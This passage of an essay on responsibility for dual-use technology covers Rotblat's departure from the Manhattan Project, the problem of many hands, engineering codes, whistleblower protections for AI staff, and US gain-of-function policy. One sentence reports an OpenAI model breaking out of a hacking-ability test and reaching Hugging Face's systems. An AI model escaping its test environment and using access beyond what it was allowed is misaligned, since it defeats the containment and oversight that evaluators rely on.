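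In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin thinks that AI companies' competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. Coordination is also fragile when one holdout can do the work alone. The unilateralist's curse involves the same difficulty, since one well-meaning person acts although others have decided against it. An individual's refusal may still help start a wider one. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reports that the chief executives called for restraint after a leading Anthropic researcher resigned. The order of events doesn't prove that the resignation caused their calls.

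### Rotblat leaves the bomb project

The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build an atomic bomb, because Germany might build one too, and left when Germany had given up the attempt. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he recalls thinking of a bomb in February 1939, while still in Poland, and trying to put it out of his mind. He thought scientists should not work on weapons of mass destruction, but feared that German scientists might not have the same scruples. When Germany overran Poland, he decided to work on a bomb so that the threat of retaliation would stop Hitler from using one.

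Rotblat's argument for working on the atomic bomb was better than "someone else will build it anyway". He thought that an Allied bomb would prevent a catastrophe, not that a German bomb would make his own work harmless. His reason for doing the work would therefore last only as long as the German threat did.

Rotblat reached Los Alamos, the project's laboratory in New Mexico, in early 1944. He soon saw how much effort the Americans needed and decided that Germany was unlikely to succeed, but he stayed in case the Germans found a shortcut. That March, General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, remarked over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat describes his shock in *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his essay *Leaving the bomb project* (1985). During this period, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr told him that he feared a nuclear arms race between East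 and West. Rotblat had joined the project to deter Germany, but it was already giving another country a reason to build a bomb.

Late in 1944 Rotblat learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, and he asked to leave. According to the Federation of American Scientists (1994), British atomic scientists had known as early as the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get the bomb. They do not seem to have tried hard to alert their American colleagues, who did not accept what they did hear. Fear of a German bomb could therefore keep people at work for more than a year after some of their allies had good evidence that Germany would not get one.

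In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail to build a bomb. Rotblat recalled that the colleagues who shared his concerns most often stayed out of curiosity, to see whether their calculations were right. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared that taking a stand alone would hurt their careers. He thought most of the scientists had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

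His departure did not stop the bomb, which the project tested in July 1945. If an act matters only for the harm it prevents, he achieved nothing by leaving that anyone can identify. But he left because he believed he needed a good reason to help build such a weapon and no longer had one, not because he thought the project would collapse without him. The replaceability argument reverses this burden, so that an engineer needs a good reason to refuse.

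Rotblat's case doesn't show that refusals can't spread, because the authorities suppressed his reasons for leaving. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a dossier accusing Rotblat of spying, conceded that it was worthless when Rotblat refuted it, and still forbade him to discuss why he was leaving. The official story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland, so colleagues who were afraid to take a stand alone never learned that he had refused to continue.

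Rotblat moved into medical physics and helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists met to discuss the danger of nuclear weapons. He and the organisation shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Forty years after the project, he still could not guarantee that he would act differently in a similar situation.

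## Responsibility shared among many engineers, and what professional codes ask

Rotblat knew what weapon he was helping to build. Most engineers make one part of something, and the part can look innocent even when the whole does harm. Suppose the man with the rifle lived abroad, so that the robot firm needed an export licence to ship his order. Four people could each defend themselves truthfully:

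- The engineer who wrote the gait software, which keeps the robot on its feet, made it to walk, and it walks the same way whatever it carries.
- The designer drew the rail for cameras and never heard about this buyer.
- The salesman ran the firm's usual checks, and the buyer passed. The buyer did ask how much recoil the rail could take, but the salesman didn't see why that mattered.
- The official who granted the licence read an application for an inspection robot, and nothing in it was false.

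The designer would probably have guessed the truth if the salesman had passed on the question. The firm's staff together had enough information to see the danger, but no one person had all of it.

Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for it. Part of the difficulty is finding out who did what, which an investigator with access to everyone's email might manage. But Thompson argues in *Designing Responsibility* (2017) that a gap in responsibility often remains even then, because the individual faults seem too small for the harm. A death may result partly from a minor lapse, such as failing to pass on a customer's question.

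Thompson still thinks that people give up on individual responsibility too early. In a large organisation, someone else would often have done the same work, but if that excuses one employee, it also excuses every possible replacement, and then nobody is responsible. He therefore counts an act as a cause if the result would not have happened without it, leaving aside anything else that would have brought about the same result. He also recommends describing the outcome narrowly. It may be impossible to say who caused "the shooting", but fairly easy to say who decided that sales staff need not report odd questions. A manager also cannot plead ignorance just because she did not foresee a particular mistake. If she pays staff by the order, she should expect some to check customers carelessly.

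### Four barriers in computing

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued in 1996 that computers make it harder to hold people to account, and she described four barriers to doing so. She relied on Joel Feinberg's view that people are to blame for a harm if they caused it and were at fault. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, restates the four barriers and applies them to machine learning.

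When many people work on a program, it is hard to tell who caused a harm. No single person in the company makes every decision about the program, separate teams write its parts, it depends on other programs, and the fault may lie in the hardware. Calling errors "bugs" also obscures fault, because it treats them as natural hazards that no programmer could avoid. Blaming the computer, which Nissenbaum compares to blaming the bullet for a shooting, hides the person who ought to answer for the harm. The last barrier is ownership without liability. Companies own the software but disclaim responsibility for it in the terms that users click to accept.

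Machine learning has made some of this worse. Developers often start from another company's general-purpose model, itself the work of many people, and put it to a use its makers never specified. Errors are also easier to excuse. If tests suggest that a skin cancer detector will be right 94 percent of the time, its developers can say they expected the mistakes, and if its accuracy then falls well below that, they can call the drop a bug. Cooper and colleagues nevertheless regard tracing such harms as a solvable technical problem.

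Two of the barriers matter less when someone misuses a machine on purpose. Nobody would attribute the rifle to a software bug, and nobody would blame the robot for a shot its owner fired by remote control. These barriers would matter if software chose the target, or if a stranger broke into the robot's software through a security flaw. The fourth barrier is already lower in the European Union, where the new product liability rules cover software.

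### Seumas Miller's joint responsibility

In a chapter of Rappert and Selgelid's collection, Seumas Miller (not the Miller who criticised Pitt) tries to explain shared responsibility without supposing that a group has a mind of its own. He begins with joint action. Several people act jointly if they share a goal that none of them can reach alone, each does his part on condition that the others do theirs, and they all know this. Joint actions can combine into larger ones. A mortar squad, a group of pilots and an infantry platoon each act jointly, and together they fight a battle. In the same way, the robot firm's software, hardware and sales teams together produce and sell a robot.

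If people are jointly responsible for an action, and the action or its foreseeable outcome is morally significant, each of them is normally morally responsible for it, jointly with the others. Collective responsibility is therefore a responsibility that individuals share, though not necessarily equally. If five men each stab a sixth and he dies, Miller holds each of them fully responsible, even though no one wound was necessary or sufficient to kill him. By contrast, each of the many scientists who worked on the human genome project might have only a minimal share of responsibility for its results.

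Miller's account fits the robot case better than Kutz's, which requires the designer and the buyer to have acted together, and they didn't. For Miller, it is enough that the designer, the gait engineer and the salesman acted together to make and sell the robot, if the shooting was a foreseeable outcome. The licensing official doesn't share their goal, since her job is to check what the firm wants to sell, so she seems to be separately responsible for her own decision.

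The stabbing is a poor guide to how much responsibility the engineers bear, because all five men took part in the attack. Miller says a person's responsibility may diminish if someone else directly causes the harm, and may disappear if the harm was improbable, far in the future and dependent on many other people's choices. He also separates responsibility for a harm from responsibility for failing to take adequate precautions against it, and puts many dual-use cases in the second category. The robot firm probably belongs there too, because its staff did not shoot anyone but had not set up a way for a strange question about recoil to reach someone who would understand it.

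Miller draws duties from a principle much like Forge's, that nobody should foreseeably give others the means to do great harm intentionally. The word "great" matters, and a single armed robot may fall below the threshold while a thousand would not. Since scientific knowledge is usually the product of joint work, he argues that preventing its misuse must be joint work as well:

- **Scientists** have this duty as human beings, whatever their employers want. It can conflict with their jobs, for instance if a government orders a biodefence laboratory to study pathogens that resist vaccines.
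- **Institutions** such as universities and companies should help to educate researchers about misuse and regulate potentially harmful work. Miller thinks training and rules on physical security should be compulsory.
- **Governments** might license certain techniques and the laboratories that use them, and agree on ways to verify that other countries keep to treaties.

Miller doesn't expect any of these groups to do its part without outside pressure. Thousands of scientists have worked on weapons of mass destruction, so he thinks it naive to leave everything to the profession. A company may go ahead with a dangerous experiment because it expects a less scrupulous competitor to do so, and universities compete for status and money. Governments could restrain companies and universities, but governments also compete with one another, and no enforceable international law restrains them. Miller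 therefore explains who has duties more clearly than who could make governments carry out theirs.

### Holding the organisation responsible

Many philosophers hold that an organisation can be responsible in its own right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* lists corporate fraud and the manufacture of unsafe products among the harms that prompt this view. According to Thompson, the view's main attractions are that it avoids blaming individuals unfairly and identifies whoever is best able to compensate victims and make reforms. The robot firm, unlike the gait engineer, can pay the victim's family and change its sales procedures.

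The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* asks how to hold a group responsible for what a few members did without treating the others unjustly, but also how to prevent such harms without holding the group responsible. Thompson thinks the long debate over whether an organisation is a moral agent has little practical importance here. A court can fine a firm whether or not it is a moral agent, and real people bear the cost in both cases. He objects only to holding the organisation *alone* responsible, because that treats all its members as equally guilty or equally innocent.

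Thompson's example is the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001. It deliberately blamed no individuals, and one of its chairmen later explained that naming people would have broken up the commission. Thompson finds this choice politically understandable but thinks it made the report a worse guide for later officials.

He proposes that organisations put particular people in charge of finding and correcting organisational flaws. These overseers need to be independent of the people they check, but they also need inside knowledge, which usually comes from working closely with those people. At the robot firm, the overseer might be an engineer who sees every unusual order, can stop a shipment and earns no commission. She would be one more person sharing responsibility, but if another question about recoil went unnoticed, everyone would know that it had been her job to notice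 it.

### What the codes ask

Professional codes address individuals. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), an American body, tells members in its *Code of Ethics for Engineers* not to use a corporation as a "cloak" for unethical acts. The other two codes compared here are the *Code of Ethics* of IEEE, a large international society of electrical and electronics engineers, and the 2018 code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which it publishes in a booklet with worked cases.

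| Code | Public welfare | Unintended harm | Misuse by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSPE | Engineers must "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public" | No general rule, but engineers whose judgment is overruled must give notice if life or property is in danger | Silent |
| IEEE | The same duty, with prompt disclosure of "factors that might endanger the public" | No general rule beyond that disclosure | Silent, though members should improve understanding of technology's "societal implications" |
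| ACM | The public good should be the central concern of all computing work | Those responsible must undo or mitigate it as far as possible | If misuse is predictable, the best option may be not to build the system |

The NSPE rule on danger could cover a buyer with a rifle, but it applies only after someone has overruled the engineer. She must then notify her employer or client and "such other authority as may be appropriate". A designer who never raises the matter cannot be overruled, so she has only the general duty to the public to guide her. The NSPE's confidentiality rules also complicate disclosure. One forbids revealing information without consent except where the code itself requires it, but another protects a client's business affairs and states no exception. IEEE members must disclose dangers promptly, but their code does not specify to whom.

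ACM's sentence on misuse is the most direct, although it appears in a passage about computer security and leaves the decision to the professional's judgment. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, some people who commented on a draft of the code thought its rule to avoid harm was inconsistent with military and police work, where some systems cause harm by design. The drafters then distinguished more sharply between intended and unintended harm. The final code permits intended harm if those responsible make sure it is ethically justified, so the designer of the gun mount could comply if she had a good enough justification. Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* quotes a clause in which ACM asks for frequent reassessment of systems whose future risks nobody can reliably predict.

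The preamble to an older code for software engineers, the IEEE-CS/ACM Joint Task Force's *Code of Ethics*, comes closer to the subject. It states that software engineers can enable other people to do good or cause harm. None of these codes binds non-members. For example, ACM's *Code of Ethics Enforcement Procedures* allows complaints only against members.

### Whether codes change what engineers do

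*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether the ACM code affects the decisions of 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience. Participants imagined joining a company as a lead developer, then responded to 11 short dilemmas by choosing one of two actions or answering "unsure". The researchers told a randomly chosen half that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, and showed them a brief version with a link to the rest. They told the others only that the company had strong ethical standards.

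The code made no statistically significant difference to the answers on any of the 11 dilemmas, for students or professionals. The groups were small, though, so it may have had an effect that the experiment failed to detect. On one question about intellectual property, 71 percent of the professionals who saw the code gave the most popular answer, against 50 percent of those who did not, but even this gap was not significant after the researchers corrected for running so many tests. The comparison group had also just read about strong ethical standards, so the experiment tested what the code adds to a general reminder to behave well. It also measured what people said they would do, in a questionnaire that offered only two courses of action.

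One of the dilemmas resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers wrote software that made diesel cars run cleaner during official tests. The published counts imply that 12 of the students and 40 percent of the professionals (42 people) would have built such software. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal afterwards would have built it, a significant difference from the other students. McNamara and colleagues suggest that well-known cases may teach more than principles do. That is plausible, but students who follow such news may already care more about ethics.

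McNamara and colleagues cite earlier studies from other fields, several of which found that people made fewer unethical decisions when there was a code, while others found no significant effect. In one study of computer misuse by information systems staff, codes had little effect, and people's tendency to deny responsibility had a larger one. If that holds more widely, the salesman's sense that the rail was not his business would be a bigger problem than his not having read a code.

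### From objection to resignation

An engineer may think her firm is about to contribute to a harm, as when a designer has heard what the buyer plans to do. She can raise the matter, put it in writing, refuse the work, report it outside the firm or leave. Each step tends to require more personal sacrifice than the one before.

Raising the concern is the least risky step and may be all she needs to do, since the firm can just hold the order. But it still carries risk. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Her colleagues can't easily find out which account is true, and some may keep their own objections to themselves.

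An engineer can reduce the problem of many hands by sending her manager a dated note, which takes a few minutes and records who knew what and when. Neither of them can then claim ignorance. She would be wise to keep the note in the firm's records, because taking confidential papers home could give her employer a reason to dismiss her.

Refusing puts her pay and prospects at risk. NSPE requires engineers to refuse only when a client insists on plans that do not meet engineering standards, in which case they must notify the authorities and withdraw from the project. The rail meets every standard, so that rule does not apply to her. Whether refusing would prevent anything depends on how easily the firm could replace her, as it did in the case of George the chemist. If the rail is already in production, she may have little left to refuse.

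The Volkswagen engineers objected to managers about the software but did not take the next step of going to the authorities. By one estimate that McNamara and colleagues cite, the extra pollution caused 59 early deaths in the United States, and the scandal had cost the company about $30 billion by 2017. Going outside the firm is harder to justify when the danger is speculative and the firm is still looking into it. But if the firm is about to ship a robot to a man who has said he will shoot someone, an engineer should call the police without working through the earlier steps.

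For staff at AI companies, the legal risk of reporting concerns outside the company depends heavily on what they report. Most American state laws protect only people who report violations of the law, although New York's is broader. Many of the dangers that worry AI researchers are not illegal. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of a test of its hacking ability and reached Hugging Face's systems. It is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who saw the risk beforehand and warned a government body.

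SB 53, California's law on the most powerful AI models, protects some warnings about safety, but only if the risk is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments also narrowed the group of employees the law covers and weakened its safeguards. New York and Illinois have since passed laws on such models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these laws as dealing with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. They would give the robot firm's designer little help because they were written for the developers of the largest models.

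A bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025 would go further by protecting AI staff who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health or safety, or to national security, even if no one has broken a law. Federal employees have had similar protection for decades. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, and extended them to contractors. Congress had not passed either version when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August.

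An engineer who leaves a firm stops contributing to its work, but she also loses her access to information and her influence over what the firm does next. Her departure warns other people only if she is free to explain it, which Rotblat was not. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he put nearly $2 million of his shares at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for the right to warn the public and complaining that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns".

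## What counts as dual-use research, and the rules for the life sciences

Professional codes leave each engineer to judge when misuse is likely enough to matter. Publicly funded biologists work under more specific rules, the strictest of which apply only to dual-use research or to part of it. Applying those rules requires a definition of dual-use research, but neither philosophers nor governments have agreed on one.

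### Too narrow or too wide

"Dual use" began as an arms control term for technologies "intended for civilian application that can also be used for military purposes". Forge (2009), in *A Note on the Definition of "Dual Use"*, takes this wording from a 2004 report by the US National Research Council. This definition leaves out use by terrorists, since a terrorist group is not a military. It also includes many technologies that threaten nobody, such as a vaccine that an army gives its own soldiers.

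Philosophers now mostly define dual use by good and bad uses rather than civilian and military ones. Seumas Miller and Michael Selgelid wrote in 2007 that the dual-use dilemma arises because the same research can have "the potential to be used for harm as well as for good". *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* connects this wider meaning with a change in what worried governments. Earlier policies tried to stop technologies and materials from spreading, for instance through export controls, whereas the 2004 report treated research itself as the concern. But almost any research could be used to harm someone. For example, a study of how people form habits might help smokers quit or help a casino keep its customers.

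The bioethicist David Resnik based a test on this difficulty. He argued that a good definition must cover matters of real concern without being so wide that the controls become unmanageable. Forge accepts the test and notes that Resnik left it to others to find a definition that meets it.

*Dual-use decision making* quotes Miller and Selgelid's crude way to rank research by danger, which is to multiply the probability of a bad outcome by its severity. On this measure, a one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people is as serious as an even chance of one that kills 200, because the expected death toll is 100 in both cases. But a ranking does not show where dual use begins, and nobody has good figures for the probability that a stranger will misuse a finding. Miller's later principle about the means to do *great* harm at least supplies a rough threshold.

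Forge defines dual use by actual risk rather than mere possibility. He counts research, a technology or an object as dual use if weapons were not its main purpose and there is either a high enough risk that someone will use it to design or produce a weapon, or a great enough threat that someone will use it in an improvised one. Ammonium nitrate fertiliser can qualify because people make bombs with it and governments can restrict its sale, as Australia and Saudi Arabia do. Nails and mobile phones do not qualify, because no government could control who buys them.

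Under Forge's definition, whether something is dual use can change with time and place. He remarks that scissors are dual use from the moment a passenger goes through airport security until she leaves the baggage hall. The walking robot might be dual use in a country where people are arming such robots, but not in one where nobody has tried. The definition also assumes that all weapons development is bad, even by friendly states in their own defence, a value judgment he admits he does not defend there. Because the definition concerns only weapons, it doesn't cover laboratory accidents, however deadly.

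Hähnel (2024), in *Conceptualizing dual use*, sorts existing views by whether they locate the danger in the item itself, in the intentions of a user, or in the relationships between the people who exchange it. Official lists, such as the EU's list of goods that need an export licence, focus on the item. Hähnel finds such lists precise but objects that they are never complete, often include items for unclear reasons, do not rank items by moral importance, and grow until they are too long to use. He would combine all three views, so that an item becomes dual use only if it lends itself to both good and harm and somebody intends to misuse it.

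This is a reasonable account of when harm is imminent, but it is less useful to a funder reviewing a proposal, who rarely knows of anyone who intends to misuse the results. *Prevention of the Development or Use of Biological Weapons* describes the same problem. A reviewer would need "extraordinary insight into the minds and plans of nefarious actors" to predict how somebody might misuse a piece of knowledge.

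### Mousepox and toxic molecules

In 2001 Australian scientists published an experiment on mousepox, a virus that infects mice but not people. They were trying to control mouse plagues by making the animals infertile. Instead, their altered virus killed mice, including some vaccinated against mousepox. The smallpox virus is related to mousepox, so the paper raised the fear that somebody could use the same approach to make smallpox that defeats the human vaccine.

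The older definition fits this case badly, because the work was pest control and no army had a use for a mouse virus. The "good and bad uses" definition covers it, but also covers everything else. Miller and Selgelid's measure multiplies an enormous harm by a tiny, unknown probability, so two sensible people could get answers that differ by a factor of a thousand. Forge's definition can give different answers for the same paper at different times. When the paper appeared in early 2001, few people outside biodefence worried much about attacks with germs. That autumn, somebody posted anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. The risk that a terrorist would want such a finding then looked higher.

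The scientists did not expect their result, which is a problem for any system that reviews research before it starts. A committee could have flagged the proposal only if one of its members had foreseen a result that the specialists missed.

The second case involves toxic chemicals rather than germs. In 2022 researchers at a small American drug company described an exercise they had carried out for a conference on chemical and biological weapons. Their software predicts which molecules will be toxic, so that chemists can avoid them. They set it to look for toxic molecules instead, and within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidates, including some known chemical weapons, though the researchers didn't make any of them.

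No list of dangerous chemicals can include a molecule that nobody has thought of yet, so this case supports Hähnel's complaint about lists. He calls such software a "higher-order" risk because it can generate new dual-use problems almost by itself. The software meets Forge's definition if there is a serious risk that somebody would use it to design a weapon. People can disagree about how serious that risk is, since somebody would still have to make the substance and turn it into a weapon. Forge thinks control works best early in this process, because a group that never obtains the technique can't carry out the threat. The drawback is that knowledge also has more good uses at the earlier stages. The company's software, for example, is meant to keep poisonous drugs away from patients.

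### From Asilomar to a federal panel

In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues to hold off on certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. The following February, about 140 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their containment to the risk, and that a few experiments should wait. The organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda, so the agreement covered accidents but not misuse. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned the agreement into guidelines in 1976. In August 2026 NIH (2026) published a draft replacement that would cover all biohazards and remove unnecessary administrative requirements for low-risk research.

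Misuse became the main subject in the National Research Council's 2004 report, often called the Fink report after its chairman, the geneticist Gerald Fink. *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2015) credits the report with introducing the phrase "dual use dilemma". The report also named seven kinds of experiment that deserved review before they began, which were those that would show how to defeat a vaccine, make a pathogen resistant to drugs, make it more virulent, make it more transmissible, enable it to infect new hosts, make it harder to detect, or turn it into a weapon. Because the list defined experiments by their results, whatever the organism, it clearly covered the mousepox experiment.

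A federal advisory board then proposed a narrower category, "dual use research of concern". It covers work that can reasonably be expected to yield knowledge or products that someone could "directly" misapply to pose a "significant threat with broad potential consequences". Both quoted conditions exclude a lot of research. The government based its first general policy on this category in 2012, during a dispute over bird flu experiments, and has changed what the category covers several times since.

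| Rule | Research it covered | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 policy, extended in 2014 | Work with 15 listed agents and toxins that could produce any of seven effects | Review by funders, and later also by universities and other institutions |
| 2014 pause | Work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | No new federal money |
| 2017 framework | Work likely to create, transfer or use enhanced pathogens that could cause a pandemic | Review by a federal panel before funding |
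| 2024 policy | A longer list of agents, plus work on any pathogen that could give it enhanced pandemic potential | Review by institutions and, for the riskiest work, by the government |
| 2026 policy | Work with any biological agent that could produce one of seven outcomes and seriously harm society | A funding ban, or independent review in less clear cases |

The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012) aimed to preserve the benefits of research while reducing the risk of misuse. Scientists could immediately tell from its list of 15 agents whether the rules might apply to their work. But mousepox was not on the list, so the mousepox experiment that did much to start the debate would not have been reviewed under the policy.

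These systems did not work well. Imperiale and Casadevall concluded in 2015 that the label had failed in its main purpose of identifying research that needed extra scrutiny. They also observed that the debate had shifted over a decade from deliberate misuse to accidents. A series of safety lapses at federal laboratories in 2014 had led to the funding pause, which lasted until the 2017 framework replaced it.

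Under that framework, the federal panel had reviewed only three projects by 2022. Very few experiments may have been dangerous enough to qualify, but the panel also saw only what the funding agencies sent it, and the definition covered only pathogens likely to both spread widely and be highly virulent. That definition could miss a disease like Covid-19, which killed millions even though it killed only a small proportion of those it infected. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported that the government's advisory board wanted reviews to extend beyond pathogens with a high fatality rate, and had also discussed software that could identify ways to make a pathogen spread faster.

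The 2024 policy adopted some of this. It required special review for more studies, though Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) notes that it was narrower than an earlier proposal. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who had pushed for tighter rules for more than a decade, gave it an A minus. He told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that it was much clearer than the old guidance, but that he was disappointed the public would not get detailed information about the risky research.

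The policy was due to take effect in May 2025, but that month President Trump signed an executive order that called for an end to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function" research and for a new policy, which took more than 14 months. In the meantime, NIH suspended projects that might fall under the order. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, gives the number as 40, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Some of the suspended work concerned antibodies and did not directly involve a pathogen.

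### The policy of July 2026

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bears the date 20 July, and the White House published it eight days later. It replaces the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. Research counts as dangerous gain-of-function if it meets two conditions. It must seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

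1. making a biological agent's effects more harmful;
2. disrupting a beneficial immune response to the agent, or the effectiveness of immunization against it;
3. making it resistant to useful drugs or other treatments, or helping it to evade detection;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it can infect;
6. making a population of people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
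7. creating or reconstructing an agent that is extinct or that people have eradicated.

The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as trade losses in agriculture or a surge of patients that overwhelms hospitals. An information hazard can also count.

The seven outcomes are almost the same as the seven effects in the 2012 policy. The main changes are that the list of agents is gone and the consequence is now a ban instead of a review. "Biological agent" covers any microorganism or infectious material that can harm people, animals, plants, food, equipment or natural resources, as well as toxins from living things. Mousepox would therefore qualify. Since the virus doesn't infect people, the harm to society would come mainly from what others learned from the experiment. The reference to information hazards is presumably meant for cases like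 this.

A second category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, covers work that could lead to one of the outcomes. Elsewhere the policy explains that "potential" means a likelihood experts would call non-trivial, which excludes results that are possible but highly unlikely. The government may fund research in this second category once reviewers are satisfied that it will not move into the banned one.

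**Certification and review.** Before applying for federal money, the lead researcher must state in writing whether the project falls into either category. If it might, she analyses the risks and benefits with a committee at her institution that has at least five members who know the science. A designated official certifies every application. If a funder is seriously considering a potentially dangerous project, the researcher and the committee write a fuller assessment and a plan to reduce the risk, which go to a single new federal review body. This body should normally give its recommendation within 90 days, or within 30 for emergencies and matters critical to national security. It must publish a yearly report on its recommendations and may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers said their work was not dangerous.

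This body is less independent than the policy's term for it, "independent third party", suggests. The funding agencies set it up, government officials sit on it beside outside experts, and the agency that wants to fund a project makes the final decision. Review is still more independent than it would be if each agency judged its own projects, and the audits address a weakness of the 2017 panel, which could review only the projects sent to it.

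**Unexpected results.** Researchers must keep checking their work after they receive funding. If it turns out to meet the definition of dangerous research, they must stop immediately and tell their institution and the funder within 24 hours. This rule suits the mousepox case, where the result was unexpected, better than any review of proposals could.

**Penalties.** A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose its current federal funding and be ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years. The government may treat one employee's violation as the institution's. Grant agreements must also state that compliance is "material" to payment, a term from the False Claims Act, which allows the government to sue for fraud. The penalties extend to anyone who fails to recognise that her work has unexpectedly become dangerous, so in Feinberg's terms the government is punishing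 negligence as well as recklessness and dishonesty.

**Foreign research.** The policy bans federal funding for life-science research in "countries of concern", or by institutions and individuals of concern elsewhere abroad. China is one such country, according to 虎嗅网. The ban applies whether or not the research is dangerous, so it reflects distrust of the partner more than any definition of dual use. Before funding research in other countries, an agency must check that the institution can meet American safety and security standards.

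**Private research.** The ban covers only federal money, because stopping privately funded work would require a new law. A university that takes federal life-science funding must also look for dangerous projects funded by other sources and report them each year. The policy only encourages companies with no federal funding to follow similar procedures, but refusing could count against a company that later applies for a grant.

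**AI and computer-only work.** The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even when it designs new forms of biological agent, unless an entity of concern is involved. The rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make or modify the agent. The White House science office will convene a group of agencies to monitor developments where AI and biology meet. The policy would not cover the drug company's 2022 exercise, both because nobody made anything and because a synthetic chemical is not a biological agent.

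There is a case for regulating only laboratory work, since a computer design cannot infect anyone by itself and the same programs help to design vaccines. But the policy then relies on somebody noticing when a design is taken into a laboratory, and it would miss people with bad intentions, who will not apply for federal grants. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* describes one possible safeguard, which technology executives and scientists, including Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, requested in an open letter in June 2026. They asked lawmakers to make companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders and keep records of them.

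### Supporters and critics

Nextgov quotes Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH, on three principles behind the policy: some research is too risky to pursue, everyone in biomedical research must watch for risks, and researchers, institutions and funders must answer for how they do so. ASPR, the federal preparedness agency, adds in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* that a "single, clear standard" now replaces several complex and subjective policies, and that public trust should recover as a result.

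People outside the administration have also wanted stricter rules. In Senate testimony, Parker (2024), a biosecurity specialist, argued for stronger oversight of research that could create viruses capable of causing a pandemic. He noted that Covid-19 had reopened the debate because the virus may have come from a laboratory incident. He also praised the senators for concentrating on a small subset of especially dangerous work and leaving most of the life sciences alone. The 2026 policy more clearly meets his call for stronger oversight than his preference for a narrow focus, because it requires a written statement about every federally funded project in the life sciences.

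Microbiologists object mainly to the breadth of the ban. ASM, formerly the American Society for Microbiology, said that shutting down such broadly defined research would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should pay for safe facilities and training rather than prohibit research on detecting and treating disease. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, told reporters that the policy was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research.

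Her claim about motive is hard to establish, and the policy states that it doesn't prohibit the development of essential medical products. But a policy can have a chilling effect without that motive. Scientists who are unsure whether their projects are legal, and who could lose five years of funding if they guess wrong, have a strong reason to study something else.

Much therefore depends on how clear the definition is. Lipsitch gave the milder rules of 2024 an A minus for being specific. In 2025 he cautiously supported the executive order, while other experts called its wording vague, according to a summary of reactions by Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. After the new, stricter policy appeared, even Lipsitch, who had wanted stricter controls, said that agencies could apply it in ways that range "from too permissive to too restrictive", as Society of Environmental Journalists'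 *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* reports.

The policy's text supports him. Whether work is banned or permissible depends on whether it poses a "substantial risk" of an outcome or only the potential for it. The policy opens by stating that some research should not go ahead "in any circumstance", yet under a footnote to the definition, any contribution to medical countermeasures should be weighed against the harm. A study that breeds a drug-resistant bacterium to test a new drug could be forbidden or permissible depending on how much weight a reviewer gives that footnote. Every potentially dangerous project needs a plan to reduce risk, which the policy describes as "not a plan on how to allow" such projects, although other parts of the policy allow them.

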